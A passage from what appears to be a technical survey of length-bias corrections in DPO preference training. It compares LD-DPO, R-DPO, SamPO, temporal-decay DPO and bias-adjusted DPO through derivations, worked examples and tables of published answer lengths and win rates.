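Now suppose that the tail weight applies only to the trained model, while the reference model's log-probabilities count in full. Write $N$ for the negative log-likelihood of the excess tokens under the reference model:

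$$N = -\sum_{t=T+1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This is a positive number that usually grows with the length of the tail. The longer answer's implicit reward is then higher by $\beta(1-\alpha)N$ than with the tail weight on both models, so

$$m_{\text{trained only}} = m_{\text{both}} \pm \beta(1-\alpha)N$$

with a plus sign if the chosen answer is the longer one and a minus sign if the rejected answer is. Since $N$ doesn't change during training, the added term acts only through the gradient weight, like R-DPO's length term, and it has the same sign.

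If the excess tokens average 0.7 nats each, about the value for a probability of one half, then $N = 56$ for 80 tokens. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added term is 0.1 × 0.5 × 56 = 2.8. This equals an R-DPO penalty of 0.035 per token, 3.5 times the largest value that Park and colleagues report for their main HH tests. At the first step, the pair already has a weight of 0.06 if the longer answer won and 0.94 if the shorter one did.

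This hidden penalty depends on how predictable the tail is. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that token probabilities rise along an answer and reach about 0.9. If every excess token had that probability, the penalty would be 0.005 per token. It would be 0.003 at a probability of 0.95, which is typical of stock phrases, and 0.07 at 0.25. So if the reference model's tail counts in full, LD-DPO penalizes surprising facts in the tail far more than predictable padding.

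The penalty also scales with $\beta$, unlike R-DPO's. Dividing the penalty of 0.035 by $\beta$ gives a discount of 0.35 nats per token, which is the same at any $\beta$ because $\beta$ cancels.

An answer's score depends on the answer it is paired with, whichever models the tail weight applies to. A 200-token answer has 80 excess tokens when paired with a 120-token answer, 20 when paired with a 180-token answer, and none when paired with a longer one. Nobody sets a target length, although an older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page describes the tail as the portion beyond "the desired length". Unlike R-DPO, LD-DPO doesn't follow from a reward that belongs to the answer alone, so there is no formula for the model it would produce at its optimum.

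### What the published results suggest

Liu and colleagues' results fit better with a tail weight applied only to the trained model than with one applied to both models. In all six of their settings, LD-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were shorter than those of the model before preference training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they averaged 308 tokens, against 368 for SamPO in the same test. SamPO equalizes the token counts completely, while a tail weight of 0.5 on both models goes only halfway, so it is hard to see why that weight would shorten answers so much more. A length penalty created by weighting only the trained model would explain the difference.

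The toy model in which the language model stops with probability $p$ at every token points the same way. When the 200-token answer beats the 120-token one, the part of the margin that training can change responds to the log-odds of stopping, $a$, as follows:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} = \beta\Big[-120p + \alpha(1-80p) - (1-120p)\Big] = -\beta\big[(1-\alpha) + 80\alpha p\big]$$

For a model whose answers average 200 tokens, this is $-0.7\beta$ at $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with $-0.4\beta$ for plain DPO. The tail weight strengthens the push against stopping because it halves the effect of the longer answer's end marker and leaves the shorter answer's at full strength. If the shorter answer wins, the push reverses. With similar gradient weights and balanced data, the two pushes cancel, so tail weighting alone should not make answers shorter than they were before training. With gradient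 weights of 0.06 and 0.94, the push toward stopping is much stronger.

Liu and colleagues also found that answers became much shorter as they lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5, but that their length changed little below that. They suggest that 0.5 already removes the preference for verbosity. The hidden penalty offers a simpler explanation. In the example, the starting weight of a pair whose shorter answer won rises from 0.50 to 0.94 as $\alpha$ falls to 0.5, and lowering $\alpha$ further can raise it only to 0.996.

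None of this proves which loss the experiments used, but anyone using the method can check their own code with one batch. If the tail weight applies to both models, the loss at the first step is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every pair, because the two models are still identical. If it applies only to the trained model, the loss in the example is 0.06 when the longer answer is preferred and 2.86 when the shorter one is.

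### Correcting only the chosen or only the rejected answers

In Liu and colleagues' ablation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lengths fell on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard as well as on AlpacaEval 2:

| Answers with a tail weight | MT-Bench length | AlpacaEval 2 length | Arena-Hard length | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 323 | 393 | 560 | 40.21% |
| Chosen only | 302 | 352 | 526 | 43.39% |
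| Rejected only | 283 | 351 | 523 | 42.23% |
| Both (LD-DPO) | 247 | 308 | 485 | 44.00% |

Only one answer in a pair can be the longer one, so weighting the chosen answers changes the pairs in which the longer answer won, and weighting the rejected answers changes those in which the shorter one won. The two corrections never act on the same pair, which helps explain why their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects. On Arena-Hard, they reduce length by 34 and 37 tokens separately and by 75 together. The pattern is similar on AlpacaEval 2.

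A change in gradient weights could explain why the rejected-only correction shortens answers at all, but the change is small if the tail weight applies to both models. In the example with negative log-ratios, the weight of a pair whose shorter answer won rises only from 0.38 to 0.41. If the tail weight applies to the trained model alone, the rejected-only correction raises that pair's starting weight from 0.50 to 0.94, and the chosen-only correction lowers the starting weight of a pair whose longer answer won from 0.50 to 0.06. These two changes are equal in size and both favour short answers, which is consistent with the nearly equal length reductions on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The reductions on MT-Bench are less equal (21 and 40 tokens), but that benchmark has only 80 questions.

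A newer version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page says that DPO typically widens the margin more by making rejected answers less likely than by making chosen ones more likely. If so, there is little reason to accept Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the chosen answers drive the length on their own.

All three corrected models had higher length-controlled win rates than plain DPO. The differences among the three are too small to rank them, since a win rate near 43% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points if each verdict is either a win or a loss.

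### Padding is not always at the end

LD-DPO gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that comes after the shared length. This suits an answer that makes its points and then rambles, but not one that opens by restating the question or reaches its conclusion in the last line.

Three invented 200-token answers show the difference. Each answer's token log-ratios sum to 3.6. The rival answer has 120 tokens, and the tail weight applies to both models. In the first two rows, each padding token has a log-ratio of 0 and each content token has 0.03. In the last row, the 180 tokens of working have 0.01 each and the 20 tokens of the conclusion have 0.09 each.

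| Longer answer | DPO | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 tokens of content, then 80 of padding | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 80 tokens of padding, then 120 of content | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 180 tokens of working, then a 20-token conclusion | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The content keeps its full score when the padding comes last, but when the padding comes first, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ removes a third of the score, all of it from the content. The gradient has the same problem. If the answer with the padded opening is the chosen one, training reinforces every padding token at full strength and two thirds of the content at half strength. In the answer with the late conclusion, the tokens that may have decided the label get half weight, while the shorter answer's conclusion always gets full weight.

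One of Liu and colleagues' examples, a question about what language people speak in Argentina, suits the method. The DPO model used 209 tokens to name Spanish, list Italian, German, English and several indigenous languages, and then repeat that Spanish is dominant. The LD-DPO model named Spanish, added a sentence about the local dialect and stopped after 72 tokens.

Another of the paper's examples is a logic puzzle: Anne is cold, cold people are furry, so is Anne furry? The DPO model concluded in its first step that she is, but then worked through irrelevant people and rules and ended 231 tokens later with "Cannot be determined." The LD-DPO model gave the right answer in 43 tokens and stated it in its last line, so giving late tokens less weight during training had not made it leave out the conclusion here.

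The benchmark scores show no such damage either. On ProofWriter, the puzzle set this example comes from, LD-DPO scored 0.2 to 3.0 points above plain DPO in all six settings. On GSM8K the difference ranged from −0.6 to +1.5 points. But Liu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback's general requests, where relatively few labels are likely to depend on the last line of a long answer. Discounting the end of the longer answer would be riskier if the training data were worked solutions to mathematics problems, because two solutions may differ only in their final steps.

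### Discounting by position in both answers: temporal-decay DPO

Shao and colleagues also give late tokens less weight, but they do so in both answers and without reference to the shared length. Their temporal-decay DPO, which they abbreviate as D²PO, multiplies the log-ratio at position $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{PO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{|y_w|-1} \gamma^t\,\ell_t^{\,w} - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{|y_l|-1} \gamma^t\,\ell_t^{\,l}\right)\right]$$

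Here $\ell_t^{\,w}$ and $\ell_t^{\,l}$ are the token log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually 0.98. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives DPO. Shao and colleagues got the idea from comparing three instruction-tuned models with DPO-trained versions of the same models. The next-token distributions differed most at the start of an answer, and the difference shrank as the answer went on. They argue that training has more to gain from early tokens because the models already predict late ones with high confidence.

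The discount almost removes the effect of unequal token counts. The weights of an $n$-token answer sum to

$$S = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 49.1 for 200 tokens and 45.6 for 120 tokens at $\gamma = 0.98$, and never exceeds 50 for any length. Counting from the start of the answer, the running example with positive log-ratios has a margin of 0.10 if the chosen answer is longer and 0.09 if it is shorter. The excess tokens have a combined weight of 3.5, against 40 in LD-DPO with a tail weight of 0.5. But temporal decay also discounts tokens within the shared length. The hundredth token of either answer has a weight of 0.14, where LD-DPO gives it full weight.

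Shao and colleagues also plotted the loss of 1,000 random pairs during training. Plain DPO had a larger loss on pairs with a longer chosen answer than on pairs with a longer rejected one, and temporal decay reduced the difference. A larger loss means a smaller margin, and negative log-ratios produce the same pattern in the running example. This supports the view that plain DPO underestimates long chosen answers, although such pairs might also just be harder to learn.

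Unlike LD-DPO, temporal decay gives each answer a score that doesn't depend on its rival. Shao and colleagues derive the loss by treating each token as an action with its own reward and discounting later rewards by $\gamma$. They also bound how far the trained model can fall short of the best one when rewards count without a discount. For answers of at most $H$ tokens with rewards of at most $R$ per token, the bound is

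$$2R\,\big[(H - S) + S^2 D\big]$$

where $S$ is the sum of the weights for $H$ tokens and $D$ is the average distance between the two models' next-token distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks $H - S$ and enlarges $S^2D$, and Shao and colleagues conclude that the best $\gamma$ lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If $D$ is fixed, the bound is lowest at $S = 1/(2D)$, so their conclusion requires $D$ to lie between $1/(2H)$ and one half. For 200-token answers, $\gamma = 0.98$ is the best choice when $D$ is about 1%, and plain DPO is the best when $D$ is below 0.25%. The bound concerns reward and gives no prediction about length.

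The measured lengths are mixed. Shao and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback's original answers and on new answers that each model wrote itself, with $\beta = 0.1$. They don't state the unit of length, but AlpacaEval 2 figures of this size are normally characters:

| Model | Training answers | Before training | DPO | Temporal decay (γ = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | original | 1,971 | 1,880 | 1,954 |
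| Gemma 2 9B | original | 1,566 | 1,546 | 1,746 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | original | 1,879 | 1,821 | 1,778 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | model's own | 1,971 | 1,971 | 1,705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | model's own | 1,566 | 1,737 | 1,950 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | model's own | 1,879 | 2,081 | 1,853 |
| Gemma 2 27B | model's own | 1,633 | 1,786 | 1,893 |

Temporal decay may well improve answers, but it doesn't reliably shorten them. Although it is meant to reduce length, it gave longer answers than DPO in four of the seven tests, including all three with Gemma, and shorter ones in the other three. It raised the length-controlled win rate in every test, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Four human evaluators also preferred its answers with Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, by 116 to 48 with 36 ties.

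In all six tests with the three smaller models, answers were 93 to 351 characters longer with stronger discounting ($\gamma = 0.95$) than with weaker discounting ($\gamma = 0.99$). If the weight on late tokens were the main cause of lengthening, stronger discounting should have made the answers shorter.

A likely reason is that discounting also shrinks the whole margin. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the token weights in an answer add up to no more than 20, however long it is. This resembles training with a much smaller $\beta$, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers in Park and colleagues' tests. By default, Shao and colleagues start counting at the beginning of the prompt, so after a 100-token prompt the first token of the answer has a weight of only 0.13. When they compared temporal decay with DPO at $\beta = 0.01$ on the models' own answers, temporal decay gave shorter answers for three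 of the four models and answers of practically the same length for Gemma 2 9B (1,950 against 1,948).

The end markers may also matter. In the running example, they have weights of 0.09 in the shorter answer and 0.02 in the longer one, so training has little direct influence on when the model stops. LD-DPO keeps the shorter answer's end marker at full weight. If its tail weight applies only to the trained model, LD-DPO also gives most of the influence to pairs in which stopping early was better.

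## Estimating the length bias from the labels

Suppose two groups of annotators compare a long answer with a short one. The first group finds the long answer more useful because it contains details they need. The second group finds both equally useful but likes long answers. If the preference is equally strong in both groups, each might choose the long answer 73% of the time. Their labels would then be identical, even though only a model trained for the first group should write longer answers.

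In R-DPO, the developer sets the penalty per token by hand. Ferrara and colleagues try to learn the correction from the votes with bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), a method from September 2026. It works for any property that a program can detect in an answer, such as length, formatting or the name in a signature, but the developer has to declare the property in advance.

### A learned bias inside the sigmoid

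Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the declared attribute and 0 if it doesn't. BA-DPO assumes that annotator $k$ judges an answer by its true reward plus a bonus $b_k$ for the attribute:

$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + b_k\,\delta(y_1) - r(x,y_2) - b_k\,\delta(y_2)\big)$$

Replacing $r$ with the implicit reward, as in DPO, gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m + b_k d)\big], \qquad d = \delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)$$

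where $m$ is the DPO margin. The number $d$ is 1 if only the chosen answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 if they agree. The bias term has the same position as R-DPO's length term, but training adjusts $b_k$ along with the model. With every $b_k$ at zero, this is plain DPO.

The gradient for the model is DPO's with a different weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m - b_k d)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

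In the running example, where the answers have 200 and 120 tokens, a bias of 0.8 gives the same weights as R-DPO at $\alpha = 0.01$. These weights are lower than DPO's if the longer answer was preferred and higher if the shorter one was.

The gradient for a bias is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_k} = -\frac{n_k}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_k\big[\sigma(-m - b_k d)\,d\big]$$

where $n_k$ of the $N$ judgments come from annotator $k$ and the average is over those judgments. Each win for an answer with the attribute pushes $b_k$ up, and each loss to an answer without it pushes $b_k$ down.

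If the dataset doesn't record who voted, the pooled version of BA-DPO learns a single $b$ for everyone. Otherwise each annotator can have a separate $b_k$, but the average of the $b_k$ changes slowly during training. With $K$ annotators who contribute equally, a step of plain gradient descent moves each $b_k$ only $1/K$ as far as it would move a pooled bias with the same average gradient. Ferrara and colleagues therefore write $b_k = \bar b + \varepsilon_k$, where every relevant judgment updates the shared mean $\bar b$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is annotator $k$'s deviation from it.

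On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, separate biases for each annotator reached an average of 0.42, compared with 0.79 for the pooled bias. Assigning the judgments to random annotators gave almost the same average (0.44), so the low value does not depend on who the annotators were.

The trained model's input doesn't identify who will judge its answer, so the model cannot reproduce individual annotators' deviations. The deviations are still useful for identifying biased annotators. In a test with 60 simulated annotators, the learned biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher.

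### A step in place of a cost per token

On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues count an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. The correction is therefore a step, while R-DPO's grows with every token. For pairs in which the longer answer won, the two methods add these amounts to the margin:

| Lengths | Ratio | R-DPO ($\alpha = 0.01$) | BA-DPO ($b = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
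| 30 and 15 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 200 and 140 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 200 and 120 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 600 and 300 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 0.80 |

The threshold is needed because without it, the longer answer in every pair would count as long. The two answers would then differ in the attribute in 99.5% of the comparisons, leaving almost none in which length plays no part. With a threshold of 1.5, 58.7% of the judgments involve a long answer.

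Ferrara and colleagues also report how often the longer answer wins at length-ratio thresholds of 1.25, 2 and 3. Subtracting one group from the next gives the win rate within each range. The longer answer wins about 65% of the time at ratios between 1.25 and 1.5, 71% between 1.5 and 2, 74% between 2 and 3, and 74% above 3. Neither method matches this pattern well. The preference is already clear below 1.5, where BA-DPO makes no correction, and it levels off at about 2, where R-DPO's term usually keeps growing.

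Reward models show a similar curve. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The score rose almost linearly with length for short answers, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones.

### What the votes determine

Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes reveal how biased annotators are relative to one another, but not how biased they are as a group.

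1. Anna and Ben judge many pairs of one long and one short answer. In each pair, the long answer's true reward exceeds the short one's by some unknown amount $R$. The log-odds that Anna picks the long answer are $R + b_A$, and for Ben they are $R + b_B$. Subtracting one from the other removes $R$, so their votes determine $b_A - b_B$. If Anna picks the long answer 73% of the time and Ben 50%, and $R$ is the same in every pair, the difference is 1.
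2. If Ben also shares such pairs with Carla, the votes determine $b_B - b_C$, and therefore $b_A - b_C$. This works for any two annotators connected by a chain of shared comparisons.
3. Now add a constant $c$ to the true reward of every long answer and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias. The log-odds become $(R + c) + (b_k - c) = R + b_k$, as before. Every vote is exactly as probable as it was, so no number of votes can reveal $c$.

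The two imagined groups differ only in $c$. The preference belongs entirely to the reward for the first group and is entirely bias for the second. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for learned rewards in general. Many rewards explain the same comparisons equally well, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

The third step needs an attribute of the answer itself, but on MultiPref an answer is long only relative to its partner, with the cutoff at a length ratio of 1.5. Among answers of 100, 140 and 200 words, only the 200-word answer counts as long, and only when paired with the 100-word one. No reward for single answers can reproduce this, because it would have to be equal for 100 and 140 words and for 140 and 200 words, but different for 100 and 200. Votes on all three pairs could therefore reveal the bias,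 but only if annotators' preferences changed suddenly at a ratio of 1.5, and the win rates suggest that they don't.

### Choosing the shared level

The choice of $c$ has a large effect on the trained model. At the exact optimum, moving $c$ from the bias into the reward multiplies the odds of a long answer over an otherwise equivalent short one by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of 0.8 multiplies the odds by about 3,000.

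By default, BA-DPO keeps the level of the reference model. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, and all biases start at zero. The biases have a much higher learning rate than the model, so they take up most of the shared preference before the model does. The loss would be equally low if the model took up the preference instead.

Ferrara and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on the answer that most annotators chose in each comparison, which was more often the longer one. The reference model has therefore probably already learned some of the preference for longer answers, and BA-DPO doesn't remove that part.

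The alternative is to set a target. If the reference model produces the attribute at a rate $p$ and the developer wants a rate $t$, the shift is

$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

This suits attributes with an obvious fair rate. Ferrara and colleagues used it on a model that DPO had trained to sign its answers with a woman's name 96% of the time. They brought the rate down to 50% by training the model further with a fixed offset, which had to be larger than the formula's value. Length has no obvious fair rate, so they regard the reference model as the only sensible starting point for length.

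They also suggest collecting a few judgments from annotators known to be unbiased, whose $b_k$ would be zero, but they haven't tried it. A related approach is to change only the length of an answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to be wordier and asked people to compare the two versions. Reward models preferred the wordier version 60% of the time. Any preference for the rewrite is bias if it adds nothing useful, but this is hard to guarantee. In the paper's example, the longer text on the benefits of exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, which the short text doesn't mention.

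### Learned and offline estimates

On MultiPref, the longer answer is preferred in 73% of the pairs that differ in length. Ferrara and colleagues call the corresponding log-odds, $\log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99$, the offline estimate because computing it requires no training. The biases learned during training are lower.

The gradient for the pooled bias explains how the two numbers are related. It is zero when

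$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sigma(m_{\text{long}} + b) = \text{number of wins for the longer answer}$$

where the sum runs over the pairs that differ in length and $m_{\text{long}}$ is the longer answer's implicit reward minus the shorter one's. Before training, every $m_{\text{long}}$ is zero, so the solution is the offline estimate of 0.99. If the model then comes to favour the longer answer by 0.2 in every pair, the solution falls to 0.79. The learned bias is what remains of the preference for length after the model has taken up its share.

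That share may not be the part of the preference that longer answers deserve. Ferrara and colleagues' test with simulated annotators is a useful check. They signed UltraFeedback answers with invented names and gave the annotators known biases toward women's names and toward names common among Black Americans. The names had no effect on quality, so a perfect method would attribute the whole preference for those names to bias.

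| Attribute | True average bias | Offline estimate | Learned bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer, 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | unknown | 0.99 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Longer answer, 8-billion-parameter Llama model | unknown | 0.99 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Longer answer, 7-billion-parameter Mistral model | unknown | 0.99 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Woman's name | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Black-coded name | 1.13 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.68 |

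For the names, both estimates are well below the true values. When two answers also differ in quality, the better one often wins regardless of the name signed to it, which pulls the win rate toward one half. On pairs that were identical except for a woman's name, the offline estimate was 0.95, close to the true 1.00. For the other attribute, it stayed at 0.70 even on pairs that differed only in that attribute, because one group of annotators had the opposite bias and their votes partly cancelled out the other annotators' votes.

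The offline estimate for length can therefore be too high if longer answers often deserve to win, or too low if other differences in quality hide some of the bias. The learned value depends partly on the model and its training, since all three models trained on the same votes but their estimates range from about 0.6 to 0.8. Starting the pooled bias at 0.99 instead of zero made little difference, with a final value of 0.84 for the smallest model. Some of the gap of 0.2 to 0.4 between the offline and learned values may reflect length that readers really want, but the gap doesn't measure how much.

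### When the right length depends on the question

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating length the same way for every question, because people want a long answer to "Explain to me like I'm five" but a short one to a question about what makes garlic spicy. Its reward model gives each answer a quality score and a length score, and a third component uses the question to set the weight of the length score.

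They compared it with an ordinary reward model and two that suppress the effect of length for all questions. One trains on data balanced by length, and the other, ODIN, learns a separate length score and discards it.

| Reward model | Agreement with human votes | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% |
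| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% |
| Length weight set by the question | 63.2% | 30% | 47% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and those in the fourth "length-neutral", but they sorted the pairs by which answer won, without looking at the question. Using the same moderate length weight for every question could also produce error rates between the extremes. The gain in agreement is small, and with Llama-3-8B the ordinary model did better (64.5% against 63.3%).

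Agreement with the votes is also a doubtful measure, because a model that ignores a bias should predict biased votes less accurately. Zhao, Cai and colleagues point out that ranking answers by length alone would give a perfect score on the pairs where the longer answer won.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides better evidence that the preference for longer answers varies, based on 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on average, on a 100-point scale. This effect was 1.7 points stronger on controversial topics and grew with the length of the prompt. It also differed between people. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less, which suggests that part of the preference is deliberate. But half the answers had 57 words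 or fewer, so extra length may have been more useful than it would be in the much longer answers of current models.

Shortening every answer can also do more harm on some questions than on others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter and more confident, and it got open-ended factual questions wrong more often, but its multiple-choice score didn't change.

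A model trained with a single coefficient can still learn different lengths for different questions. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the longer answer are 1.4 for explanations and 0.2 for simple facts. With $b = 0.8$, the model has to fit the remaining 0.6 for explanations and −0.6 for facts, so it still learns to make explanations longer. This is the right result if the annotators' bias is 0.8 in both cases. A single coefficient is wrong if the bias depends on the question. For example, if the bias is 1.4 for explanations and 0.2 for facts, and extra length is useful in neither case, the model's explanations will be too long and its factual answers too short.

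BA-DPO can handle several attributes at once, so a developer could declare long explanations and long factual answers as separate attributes. The votes would then determine the total preference for each, 1.4 and 0.2, but still not how much of each total is bias and how much is usefulness.

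## How much added length each method removes

In published tests, R-DPO and LD-DPO usually bring answers back to about their length before DPO, or shorter. BA-DPO removes about half of the added length. SamPO's results range from removing 59% of the added length to producing answers clearly longer than DPO's. Most of these figures come from three papers, each of which introduced one of the methods it tested.

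### The removal table

The share of lengthening removed compares a method's answers with those of DPO and of the reference model. Take the run of Liu and colleagues with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, the model's answers averaged 326 tokens before preference training, 393 after DPO and 318 after R-DPO, so R-DPO's share is

$$\frac{393 - 318}{393 - 326} = \frac{75}{67} = 112\%$$

R-DPO removed all 67 tokens that DPO had added, and 8 more.

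The table applies this calculation to the lengths in all three papers. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on UltraFeedback. For each family, they started once from a base model they had fine-tuned on ordinary conversations and once from the publisher's chat model. Lu and colleagues trained Tulu 2 on the same data and also measured length on AlpacaEval 2. The MultiPref rows come from Ferrara and colleagues, who averaged three runs with different random seeds and measured length on 300 held-out prompts. The two BA-DPO figures are for its two versions, one with a single bias for everyone and one that adds a deviation for each annotator.

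| Model | Reference length | DPO length | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 148% | 15% | 126% | – |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 74% | 9% | 109% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 118% | 51% | 134% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 112% | 37% | 127% | – |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 116% | 55% | 158% | – |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 113% | 59% | 127% | – |
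| Tulu 2 13B | 262 | 372 | 111% | 30% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, MultiPref | 288.6 | 384.5 | 77% | −38% | – | 45%, 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiPref | 309.7 | 378.2 | 89% | −7% | – | 50%, 46% |
| Mistral 7B, MultiPref | 312.7 | 394.8 | – | – | – | 48%, 52% |

Removing a higher share of the added length isn't necessarily better. LD-DPO removed 158% of it on the Qwen2 base model, so its answers were 18 tokens shorter than those of the model before DPO.

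The table leaves out Lu and colleagues' run with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where DPO added almost no length (from 421 to 422 tokens). R-DPO still shortened the answers to 377 tokens.

Liu and colleagues measured this same model's answers on the same benchmark at 326 tokens before training and 393 after DPO. The different starting lengths must come from how the two teams sampled the answers or counted the tokens. Lu and colleagues also trained for longer, three passes through the data in batches of 128 pairs, while Liu and colleagues made one pass in batches of 32. Raw token counts from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even the amount of length that DPO adds to a given model depends on the set-up.

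LD-DPO removes a larger share of the added length than R-DPO in five of the six settings where both appear, but its advantage is less consistent on other prompts. On MT-Bench, R-DPO gave shorter answers for all three base models (for example, 137 tokens against LD-DPO's 163 for Qwen2). On Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues ran only for the chat models, LD-DPO was shorter for two and R-DPO for one. They also tried a range of tail weights for LD-DPO but only one penalty coefficient for R-DPO, so I would not rank the two methods on these numbers.

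### How firm the percentages are

The shares are less exact than they look because DPO often added few tokens. Liu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues give one average length per method in these comparisons and don't report how much it varies between training runs. The only indication comes from three seeds of Iterative SamPO, whose average lengths differed by up to 6 tokens. For the Llama 2 chat model, where DPO added 35 tokens, that difference would change the share by 17 percentage points. SamPO removed 9% of the added length in that row, or 3 tokens, which may well be chance.

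Tulu 2's developers also released their own DPO model, whose answers averaged 382 tokens, 10 more than those of the DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained. With the released model as the baseline, SamPO removes 36% of the added length instead of 30%.

The MultiPref figures are more reliable. Ferrara and colleagues give 95% intervals over their three seeds, and R-DPO's share is 77 ± 10% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 89 ± 4% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The intervals for BA-DPO are similar in size, except on Mistral, where the pooled version's share is 48 ± 29% because its answers were clearly longer in one run than in the other two, while DPO's average length was stable.

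R-DPO's figures show little sign of researchers favoring their own method, although they have an incentive to. Every R-DPO entry in the table comes from people who were proposing something else. The share of added length removed can be calculated for only one test by R-DPO's developers, Park and colleagues. In that test, R-DPO removed 29% of the length that DPO had added to Phi-2's answers on MT-Bench. SamPO did about as well when its developers tested it (30%) as when Liu and colleagues did (9 to 59%). The figures for LD-DPO and BA-DPO come only from the teams that developed them, so there are no independent results here to compare them with.

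The MultiPref runs also included Group-DRO, which has no length correction and gives more weight to the annotators whose votes the model currently predicts worst. Its answers were slightly longer than DPO's, so the shares of added length it removed were −6% and −5%. Nearly all the annotators prefer longer answers, so reweighting them does little to reduce length.

### R-DPO over several rounds of training

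R-DPO's weakest result comes from iterative training. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* reports that R-DPO shortened answers from 1,709 to 1,613 characters, a reduction of about 20 tokens.

The experiment started with a Mistral 7B model whose answers averaged 901 characters. Ordinary DPO on 10,000 labelled pairs raised the average to 1,409, and four further rounds on newly generated answers raised it to 1,709. R-DPO's penalty applied only during those four rounds, and it removed 96 of the 300 characters they added, or 32%. This is a fairer figure than the 12% obtained by counting all 808 characters added since before any DPO.

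In the Storm-7B experiment of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, the same loss stopped practically all of the growth after the first round.

A mistake in the loss may explain the difference. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* prints R-DPO's length term outside the sigmoid, where it would be a constant with no gradient and the penalty would do nothing. This may be only a misprint, and checking the code would show whether it is. After the first round, answers averaged 1,385 characters with a coefficient of 0.01 and 1,519 with 0.1, so the coefficient seems to have had some effect, though answers were longer with the larger penalty.

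### The held-out gap

Token counts measure how much a correction changed the length of the model's answers, but not whether the model still scores longer answers higher. Ferrara and colleagues test that separately on held-out human judgments, by checking how often the trained model gives the higher implicit reward to the answer the annotator chose. They compute this accuracy once for pairs in which one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and once for pairs closer in length. The held-out gap is the first accuracy minus the second.

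Annotators tend to choose long answers, so a model that has learned this preference will predict their choices better when the answers differ in length. A large positive gap is a sign of length bias, and a negative gap means that the model does worse on pairs whose lengths differ.

| Method | Gap, 0.5B model | Gap, 8B model | Accuracy, similar lengths | Accuracy, one answer much longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
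| DPO | 0.126 | 0.095 | 52.1% | 64.0% |
| SamPO | 0.088 | 0.061 | 51.5% | 61.7% |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 0.019 | 0.034 | 51.6% | 52.6% |
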